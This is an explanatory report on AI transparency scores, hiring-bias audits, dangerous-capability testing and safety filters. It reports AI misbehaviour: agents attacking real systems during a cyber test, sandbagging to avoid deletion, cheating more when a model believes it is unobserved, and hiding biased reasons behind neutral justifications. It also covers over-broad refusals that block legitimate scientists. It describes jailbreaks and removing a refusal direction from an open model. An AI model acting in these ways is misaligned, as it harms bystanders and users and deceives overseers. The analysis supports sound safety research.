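*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's CRFM research centre and its partners, rates 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, models and effects on society. The latest scores, from December 2025, averaged 41, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights but scored only 32 and 26.

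Part of the fall comes from stricter marking, because the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. Some of it reflects less openness, as Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare their own reports for the index also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent.

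Public safety can't explain most of what companies leave undisclosed. They disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Very little of this information would help someone make a weapon. It would be much more useful to a competitor, a copyright lawyer or an auditor tracing the source of a bias. IBM's score suggests that a company can publish nearly all of it and stay in business, although IBM doesn't build frontier models and so has fewer dangerous details to protect.

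Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If that is right, companies won't become much more open unless a law requires it or their customers demand it.

### What the law lets companies leave out

California and the EU both let developers remove sensitive details from what they publish. The EU rule below comes from *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

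| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Large developers' safety frameworks, and a report on each new model | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Accepted reasons for removing something | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or another law | Keeping safeguards and security effective, or protecting sensitive commercial information |
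| Must the developer explain the gap? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The Code sets no such duty |
| Who gets the full text | Nobody automatically, but the developer keeps it for five years | The AI Office, unless national security law forbids it |

Each system has a safeguard the other lacks. Under California's rules, readers can at least see that a passage is missing and roughly why. Readers in the EU may not know that anything is missing, but officials there have the complete document. The developer must send its framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, and normally sends the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. The report includes at least five inputs and outputs from each relevant test, chosen at random, which prevents the developer from picking only flattering ones. The AI Office can ask for more.

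Neither system separates commercial secrets from dangerous ones. Suppose a company redacts three passages from a system card: the name of the pathogen used in a test, the score at which the safety classifier blocks a request, and the finding that novices using the model completed a dangerous laboratory task in four of ten attempts. The company could say that all three redactions protect public safety. The first two probably do, but the third hides what the public most needs to know, and disclosing it would mainly hurt the company.

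### Different details for different readers

The usual answer is *tiered disclosure*, in which the public, vetted auditors and regulators each see a different amount. Applied to the four main secrets, it could work like this:

| | Public | Vetted auditors | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tests | Results, methods and how human experts scored | The questions and a sample of answers, read in a secure room | Random samples that the regulator selects |
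| Safeguards | How long testers took to get past them | A working copy to attack | The full design, and notice of major changes |
| Reasoning traces | Summaries, with any evidence that they mislead | Full traces from tests | Samples, and notice if traces become unreadable |
| Unreleased models | Whether a model has passed a danger threshold, and how the company uses it | Tests before the company uses it widely | The full risk assessment and all serious incidents |

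This arrangement keeps the most dangerous details from most people while still letting someone outside the company detect false claims. It also suits fairness work, because a rejected applicant could get a plain explanation and an auditor could get enough detail to check whether it was true.

The weakness of tiered disclosure is that the public has to trust the people in the inner tiers, who may lack the time or skill to read what they receive. When the Code appeared in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and worried that the office lacked the capacity to follow developments at the frontier. A regulator that reads only 40 pages of a 600-page report gives the public very little protection, and may make things worse if the company can advertise that officials have the full report.

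Storing secrets in more places also creates more chances to steal them. An office that holds the design of every leading company's safeguards would be an attractive target for spies. SB 53 requires the state to limit access to reports on internal models to staff who need them, and regulators can reduce the risk further by inspecting the most sensitive material on the developer's premises without taking copies.

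### Who checks the secrets

The Austrian credit case offers a model for checking secrecy claims. The Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the affected person may see. National law can't give trade secrets priority as a general rule. The case also shows why someone independent has to examine the information. According to the Austrian court, the information that the agency had given the woman showed a very good credit rating, although its actual profile of her had led to the refusal.

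The same procedure would work for the system card with three blacked-out passages. An independent reader would see the full text and assess who could do harm with each passage. Any passage that an attacker could use would stay secret. If only a competitor could use it, the company would have to show that its loss from disclosure outweighed the public's interest in knowing. The reader could then order the company to restore the four-in-ten result and publish a short note confirming that the other two redactions were justified.

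Nobody has quite this job today. California doesn't assign an official to compare the published and full versions. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, but an outsider who can't see the missing passage will struggle to show that a statement was misleading. The AI Office has the full text, but the Code doesn't require it to rule on whether the public summary leaves out too much. That would add fairly little to its work, since it has to read the Model Report anyway.

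Developers should also stop keeping information secret once the risk of publishing it has mostly passed. A classifier's blocking score is no longer sensitive after the developer replaces the classifier, and a test question is much less dangerous once the same information is in textbooks. SB 53 already requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, and they could use that review to justify again whatever they still withhold.

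An independent reader can recover only the information that the company wrote down. Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier frameworks often leave out the reasoning behind their thresholds, so a regulator must require developers to record that reasoning before anyone can decide who should see it.

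## Bias tests and dangerous-capability tests

System cards report results from different kinds of test, which support different conclusions. A bias test measures how a system treats groups of people on average. A dangerous-capability test is meant to find out whether a model can do a particular harmful thing at all, so one success can be enough to show that it can.

### A hiring audit under Local Law 144

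New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the law applies to companies anywhere in the world that use such tools on applicants living in the city.

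The main result is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. An invented example with 400 applicants shows why the combinations matter.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |
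| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.6 |

For Black women the ratio is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, below the customary threshold of 0.8 (the four-fifths rule). But the tool selects 40 per cent of all women and 50 per cent of all men, a ratio of exactly 0.8. It also selects 40 per cent of all Black applicants and 50 per cent of all white applicants, which gives the same ratio. An auditor who checked sex and race only separately would find no ratio below the threshold.

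Group size matters too. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance. If the tool had selected three of ten Black women and five of ten white men, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance could easily explain it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination claim.

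When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that this ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women might score above the median, giving a perfect ratio of 1. But if recruiters read only the top 40 of the 200 applications, and 30 of those come from men, women are a third as likely as men to have their applications read.

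An auditor can calculate impact ratios from ordinary records, without knowing who would have done the job well. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes this as a practical advantage, but warns that equal ratios don't show that a tool judges qualifications accurately. A tool that picked applicants at random would pass. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave open whether the audit covers only the tool or also the recruiters' decisions.

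### Breaking into a simulated company

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a dangerous-capability test in which models tried to break into a simulated corporate network without human help. The institute (AISI) built the network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The control, an older model called GPT-5.6 Sol, never gained access. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

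AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards before the test. This was part of *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Testers may also give the model hacking software, allow it many attempts, or fine-tune it for the task, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. They do this because an attacker may put in the same effort, and a model that fails one test might have passed a more thorough one. A hiring auditor, by contrast, tests the tool as the employer uses it.

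The results show a large change between two generations of models, but not that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended company. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models a head start. The public version also has its safeguards on.

Good elicitation can be dangerous, and hiring audits have no comparable risk. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber test because real attackers would have it. In a few runs the agents acted against real systems, and Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing its test designs, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment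 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### What 300 trials without a failure can show

When a model refuses 300 dangerous requests out of 300, its failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

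p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

An upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate would be good enough for many products, but not for a general-purpose model that may receive millions of dangerous requests. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would have to run about 3 million trials without a failure and grade every one.

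Even 3 million trials might not be enough, because the calculation assumes that testers draw requests from the same mix as users, whereas attackers choose their requests deliberately. If one wording in 10,000 always gets past the safeguards, a test of 300 random wordings has only a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Once an attacker finds that wording and posts it online, the safeguards fail every time somebody uses it. For misuse, the average failure rate is therefore less useful than the time and skill an expert needs to find a wording that works.

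The same arithmetic applies to capabilities. A model that fails a hacking exercise 12 times out of 12 could still have a true success rate of 22 per cent, which would give someone who made ten attempts a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. Twelve successes out of 12 imply a true rate of at least 78 per cent under the same conditions. A few runs can therefore establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but ruling it out takes many more runs and requires testers to have drawn out the model's best performance.

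### Hiring bias that appears in realistic settings

An impact ratio can't show why a tool selects fewer people from one group, because the groups may differ in experience as well as race. To isolate the effect of race, researchers give a model two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name. Any consistent difference in its decisions must come from what the name suggests.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied this method to three commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and four open ones. The researchers gave each model real résumés from people in information technology, told it to screen the candidates, and added one of four instructions against bias. In this simple setting, the instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

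They then made the prompt more like a real employer's by adding a company's name, location and published description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Even with the instructions against bias still in place, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates. In one open model, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

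The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture had caused this, but removing them made little difference. They also could not predict which prompts would produce a bias. Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the racial gap in one setting, but the demand for the top 10 per cent brought it back.

A 12-point gap in interview rates can pass or fail the four-fifths rule, depending on the rates. Rates of 62 and 50 per cent pass with a ratio of 0.81, while rates of 30 and 18 per cent fail with a ratio of 0.6.

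The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and found a neutral-sounding justification every time. An employer checking these explanations for discrimination would have found none.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the open models' internal calculations. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference. This gave them a direction, **u**, along which the model's representation of race varied. They found the midpoint between the two groups on this direction, *b*, and then moved the activations for every résumé to that midpoint:

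**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

Here **v** is the original list of numbers and **v**′ is the edited one. If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages −1, the edit sets every résumé's value along that direction to the midpoint, 1. It leaves the rest of the information in **v** unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex, at every layer of the model.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumé gave no name but mentioned a historically Black college, even though the researchers had found the direction using a separate set of artificial examples. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

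Other work on editing has been less encouraging. An earlier experiment that Karvonen and Marks cite removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the prompt's format changed. *DSO* (2025), which presents a rival technique, reports that existing methods reduced bias in language models only modestly, with a greater loss of performance. Editing also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses a commercial model over the internet can't do it.

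### What later hiring tests found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a larger test of 14 models, giving each 24,024 pairs of Black-named and white-named candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later either had no significant gap or favoured Black-named candidates, by up to 3 points. Most newer models also favoured women.

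This partly confirms the 2025 result, because newer models were biased in the same direction. The gaps were smaller, but the prompts were also plainer, with a job posting and no description of the company's culture. Gao and colleagues did not test the internal edit.

The direction of bias can reverse when a model makes a different kind of decision. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar offered to an otherwise identical man. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1 to 2.8 per cent on average. Part of this gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as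 "technical" for men and "understanding" for women.

A Local Law 144 audit of such a model could find that it favours women but miss the lower pay, because the required ratios cover only selection and scores. An auditor of dangerous capabilities can make a similar mistake by testing whether a model answers questions about an attack but not whether it can carry one out.

### Models that notice the test

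A model has *test awareness* when it recognises that it is probably being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal signals during its safety audits, the signals in 43 per cent of transcripts suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company didn't report how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better. Different measurements of test awareness are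 also hard to compare. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that a prompt that reveals it well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The author spent a few days on the work and calls it tentative.

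Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety tests with the same models in similar real work, and all six behaved less safely in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. One plausible explanation is that a model that treats a task as a test of hacking skill will bypass a restriction it would follow in real work.

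Test awareness can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. After AISI's incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recommended treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Mythos 5 had often given invalid reasons for believing its targets weren't real. Good behaviour deserves more suspicion, since a misaligned model has a motive to behave well when watched.

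The main worry in capability tests is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers internally, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. The briefing also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, so a reviewer reading the transcripts would miss most cases.

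### Does test awareness distort bias tests?

The hiring experiments offer only indirect evidence that models decide more fairly when they recognise a test. The bias was close to zero with simple prompts that look like a test and appeared with more realistic ones. But Karvonen and Marks didn't measure test awareness, and details about an employer could affect a model's decisions in other ways. Researchers could check this by running the same pairs of résumés with and without a sentence saying that this is a test.

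A model may act differently when it recognizes a test, but bias testers have some protection against this that testers of dangerous capabilities lack. If the model becomes more generous to everybody, raising interview rates from 40 to 45 per cent for one group and from 50 to 55 per cent for the other, the gap stays at 10 points. Auditors can also use records of real applications, which the model scored during its ordinary work. Testers of dangerous capabilities cannot responsibly wait for real cases of a model helping someone with a pathogen.

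### What a good bias score says about catastrophic risk

*Safetywashing* (2024) combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks. They did on about half of them, so a developer could present a more capable model as progress on safety. Bias was only weakly related to capability, and more capable models did worse on measures of weaponisation risk.

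The weak relationship for bias may partly reflect poor benchmarks. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found statistical imbalances in many widely used benchmarks, and such noise can hide a real correlation. But the 2026 hiring results also show no simple trend. A small Llama model had the largest racial gap among the 14 models, while a larger Llama had no significant gap. OpenAI's models first favoured white names, then Black names, then neither. Cyber capability has risen much more steadily. OpenAI's models went from never breaking into Zero Energy to doing so in every completed run.

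A good bias score is therefore almost no evidence about catastrophic risk. If dangerous and harmless models pass a bias test equally often, a pass leaves the probability of danger unchanged. The exception is a model so weak that it answers at random, which would look unbiased and would also be little help to an attacker. A competence test would show this weakness more directly. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) calls the apparent fairness of some small models "vacuous neutrality" and tests their competence alongside their bias.

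A bad score on a bias test is slightly more informative than a good one. Karvonen and Marks argue that if adding a few realistic details to a prompt can bring back biases that developers have worked hard to remove, less-studied faults probably remain too. Safety training that works only on prompts resembling a test would be a serious weakness in a model that also has the knowledge needed to attack a power grid.

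### Which testing skills transfer

The matched pair is probably the most useful method that fairness researchers can offer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used it to test coding agents, asking them to grade answers that were all written by one model but labelled as the work of different models. The agents gave higher marks when the label named a more capable model, and mostly didn't disclose that the labels had affected their grading. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's coding agent but not from OpenAI's. Developers increasingly use models to check other models, as Anthropic did when Claude reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts. A safety team could swap the labels on a sample of transcripts to see whether its automated reviewer is lenient towards the company's own models.

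Hiring tests also give safety teams good reason to distrust a model's reassuring explanations. If a model can favour a candidate because of race without mentioning race in its reasoning, a monitor that reads only that reasoning could miss other influences on the model's behaviour.

The skill of editing a model's internal representations also transfers, but attackers can use it too. Karvonen and Marks note that researchers have used a closely related technique to stop models from refusing requests. Someone with an open model's weights could find the direction associated with refusal and remove it, much as a fairness team removes the influence of race.

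People who audit hiring for bias would have to learn other parts of the work from scratch. They know how to draw a representative sample and estimate an average, but testing for catastrophic misuse means searching for the worst case, which requires specialists who know what a real attack involves. A company could reasonably ask its bias team to design the controls and check the statistics of a dangerous-capability test, but it would still need biologists or professional hackers to elicit the model's best performance, and security engineers to keep the model inside the test environment.

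## Filters on training data and requests

If tests show that a model could help someone make a weapon, its developer can try to keep the relevant knowledge out of the next model or can block requests for that knowledge. Both approaches rely on software that sorts enormous amounts of text, and the software's mistakes can affect some people more than others.

### Representative data and hazardous data

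Fairness rules mostly call for adding to training data. The EU AI Act will require the vendor of a CV-sorting tool to train it on data that represents the people it will rank, because a tool trained on few applications from older women may judge them badly. Catastrophic-risk work instead calls for removing material, such as papers on making a virus spread more easily. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) observed that law and research had mostly treated data as a source of privacy, copyright and bias problems. It proposed also using data to govern the most capable models, partly by filtering out malicious content.

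Fairness and catastrophic risk reduction seldom concern the same documents. A developer can add newspapers in te reo Māori and also delete virology protocols. The two aims conflict when crude filters delete far more than anyone intended.

An early example is C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. Its creators removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally made to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Dodge and colleagues, found that the list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. The word "sex" was on the list, so a single mention could remove a page of health advice or an article about sex discrimination. The list also included slurs that members of the insulted group sometimes use among themselves. A model trained on the remaining pages has less text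 by and about these groups to learn from.

### Keeping biological threats out of a model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering training data could make an open-weight model safer. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible dangerous uses, then used software to search the training data for those terms. More than 90 per cent of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need a closer look.

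In the strictest version, the software deleted everything the list caught, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of training. A milder version added a classifier for the final stage that kept documents rated harmless based on their meaning, which roughly halved the deletions in that stage. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. On the harder of two tests of threat-related biology, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They did about as well as the model trained on unfiltered data on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

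Earlier methods for suppressing knowledge after training usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of relevant biology text. But they could still use hazardous text in a prompt, so an agent with a search engine could look up some of what the filter had removed. A second safeguard made this harder, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

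The strict filter was a word list, like the one used to filter C4. General tests of knowledge can't show whether it removed more text about some groups than others. A filter that uses disease names, for instance, could delete public-health advice for countries where those diseases are common. A fairness auditor could check for this by comparing deletion rates across topics, dialects and countries, much as an auditor of a hiring tool compares interview rates across groups.

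### Finer filters and cheap retraining

A developer can also hide individual words from a model during training and keep the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Hiding words removed as much medical ability as deleting whole documents, with less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. The effect was greater in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with hidden words predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about one 30th for whole-document filtering.

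This precision could help with fairness too. A page of sexual-health advice with one hazardous phrase would lose the phrase and keep the advice.

But even a good filter may be cheap to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. Larger models lost more of their ability with viral proteins, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. But fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. The researchers also estimated that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. Some attackers would still have neither the data nor the skill needed to do this.

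*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) supplemented filtering by adding, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about 1 billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model. That was 20 times as much as after filtering alone, but still only about 0.01 per cent of the amount of text the model had been trained on.

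| Experiment | Largest model | Material removed | Fine-tuning needed to undo it | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Documents on biological threats | Up to 10,000 steps; under $100 by a later estimate | None seen in unrelated subjects |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases | About ten times as much as for a leading method applied after training | No noticeable loss on non-medical exam questions |
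| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing | Almost none on non-viral proteins |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical documents, plus active suppression | 2.09 million tokens | Somewhat worse at biology |

All of these models are small by current standards, and two of the four experiments used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. The results still support filtering as one layer of protection. Filtering would stop a novice who downloads a model and asks it questions, but probably not a competent group with a few hundred dollars and the right papers.

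Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Anthropic has tested an alternative called GRAM, which confines knowledge of each hazardous subject to its own removable module. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, with no loss of general performance. A developer could give vetted biologists the complete model and everyone else a version without the module.

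Outsiders know little about companies' filters. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported that an experimental filter at Anthropic cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 per cent relative to random guessing and left its useful abilities intact. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss, its open model. But Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies "are incredibly secretive" about this stage of training. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a filter for weapons has the same fault as the word list for C4.

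### How a safety classifier handles a request

A developer that keeps control of its model can also screen users' requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how this works for Claude Fable 5. Staff write rules that separate permitted content from content the model should not provide. They use the rules to produce training examples, then train a smaller model, called a classifier, to tell the two kinds of content apart.

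The classifier checks whether Fable is allowed to answer each user request. If it isn't, a less capable model answers and the user sees a notice about the switch. Classifiers also check responses for harmful material.

Harmful requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones in biology because good and bad projects share many steps. A scientist making a live vaccine, for example, has to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more attackers but also inconveniences more honest users.

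### Ten dangerous requests in 100 million

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, and 10 of them are dangerous. Its classifier detects 95 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. (These figures are invented.)

| | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 99,999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.5 on average | About 100,000 |
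| Let through | 0.5 on average | About 99.9 million |

Only about 1 in 10,500 flagged requests is dangerous. The classifier is accurate, but harmless requests are so common that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. At two minutes per flag, checking them all would take more than 400 reviewers working eight hours a day.

A second, slower classifier can reduce the number of flagged requests. If it clears 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 95 per cent of the dangerous requests, about 1,000 harmless requests and 9 dangerous ones remain. Reviewers could manage that, but the service would now miss one dangerous request a day instead of one every two days.

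Now suppose one group of users makes a tenth of the requests and the classifier wrongly flags its harmless requests twice as often as everyone else's, at 0.2 per cent. The group would receive about 20,000 false alarms a day, or 18 per cent of the total, and everyone else about 90,000. The developer may also store flagged conversations for longer, in which case the group would lose more privacy.

The gap widens if the developer suspends accounts after repeated flags. Suppose each user sends 1,000 harmless requests a year and is suspended after three flags. If the errors are independent, about 8 per cent of ordinary users would lose their accounts within a year, compared with 32 per cent of users in the group, whose error rate is twice as high.

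The consequences of a flag therefore matter as much as the error rate. Suppose the developer widened the safety margin, so that detection rose from 95 to 99 per cent and false alarms from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The service would stop four more dangerous requests every ten days and wrongly flag an extra 900,000 harmless ones every day. This might be worthwhile if the dangerous requests concerned a pandemic virus and each false alarm only meant an answer from a slightly weaker model, but it would be much harder to defend if each false alarm counted towards a ban.

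### How often Fable's safeguards intervene

When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This is a rate per session, and a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests, flagging 0.25 per cent of requests would be enough to affect nearly 5 per cent of sessions. The figure also includes correct alarms, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

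The average hides large differences between users. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so a biology student might have triggered the safeguards constantly while a novelist never noticed them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even the question "What is protein?" triggered them, although Anthropic soon fixed this. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. Most users would have lost less, because Anthropic's own apps gave them an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal.

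Anthropic later narrowed the classifiers. In August it reported that biology-related switches to the weaker model had fallen by about 85 per cent, mostly because the classifiers let through everyday questions about health and education. With Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

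The August announcement says that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on dangerous content, but it gives no miss rate, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a more lenient threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is more informative about cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at the top of the company's test of harmful requests while blocking far less defensive coding than Fable 5's had.

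A good classifier can still fall short. One outside testing firm spent about 74 hours trying to get attack code out of Fable 5.1 and never obtained a working attack from that model alone. In four sessions, it succeeded with help from a less capable model after dividing the work into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. A stricter classifier would have blocked many honest users who send similar requests.

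### Blocked biologists and security researchers

The August changes did little to help professional scientists. Fable 5 continued to pass requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme for life scientists.

Security researchers have a similar problem. In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable's classifiers should block, including penetration testing and bug bounties, in which people look for flaws with the owner's permission. The classifiers can't check whether a tester has that permission. Anthropic also blocks a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, to avoid missing something worse.

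Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to have only the compiled version. This is a sensible way to separate the two groups, but it puts some defenders at a disadvantage. For example, a hospital that bought its booking system from a supplier may never have seen the source code, so it couldn't use Fable 5.1 to check the system for flaws.

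An episode in June shows how a single report can lead to a filter that disrupts honest users' work. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic said that several weaker models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Programmers therefore faced more interruptions for a small gain in safety.

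Users who know that a safeguard has intervened can at least go elsewhere. At first, Fable silently gave worse answers to people who wanted help with training advanced language models. After two days of criticism, Anthropic began telling them when it had switched them to another model. Telling users also makes unequal treatment easier to discover, because they can compare their experiences.

### Dialect, nationality and stated identity

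There is much less evidence on whether safeguards treat groups differently. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) reported that classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. In 2024 Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave Claude 3 Opus ordinary factual questions with a short description of the user. The model refused nearly 11 per cent of the questions when the description was of a less educated non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6 per cent with no description.

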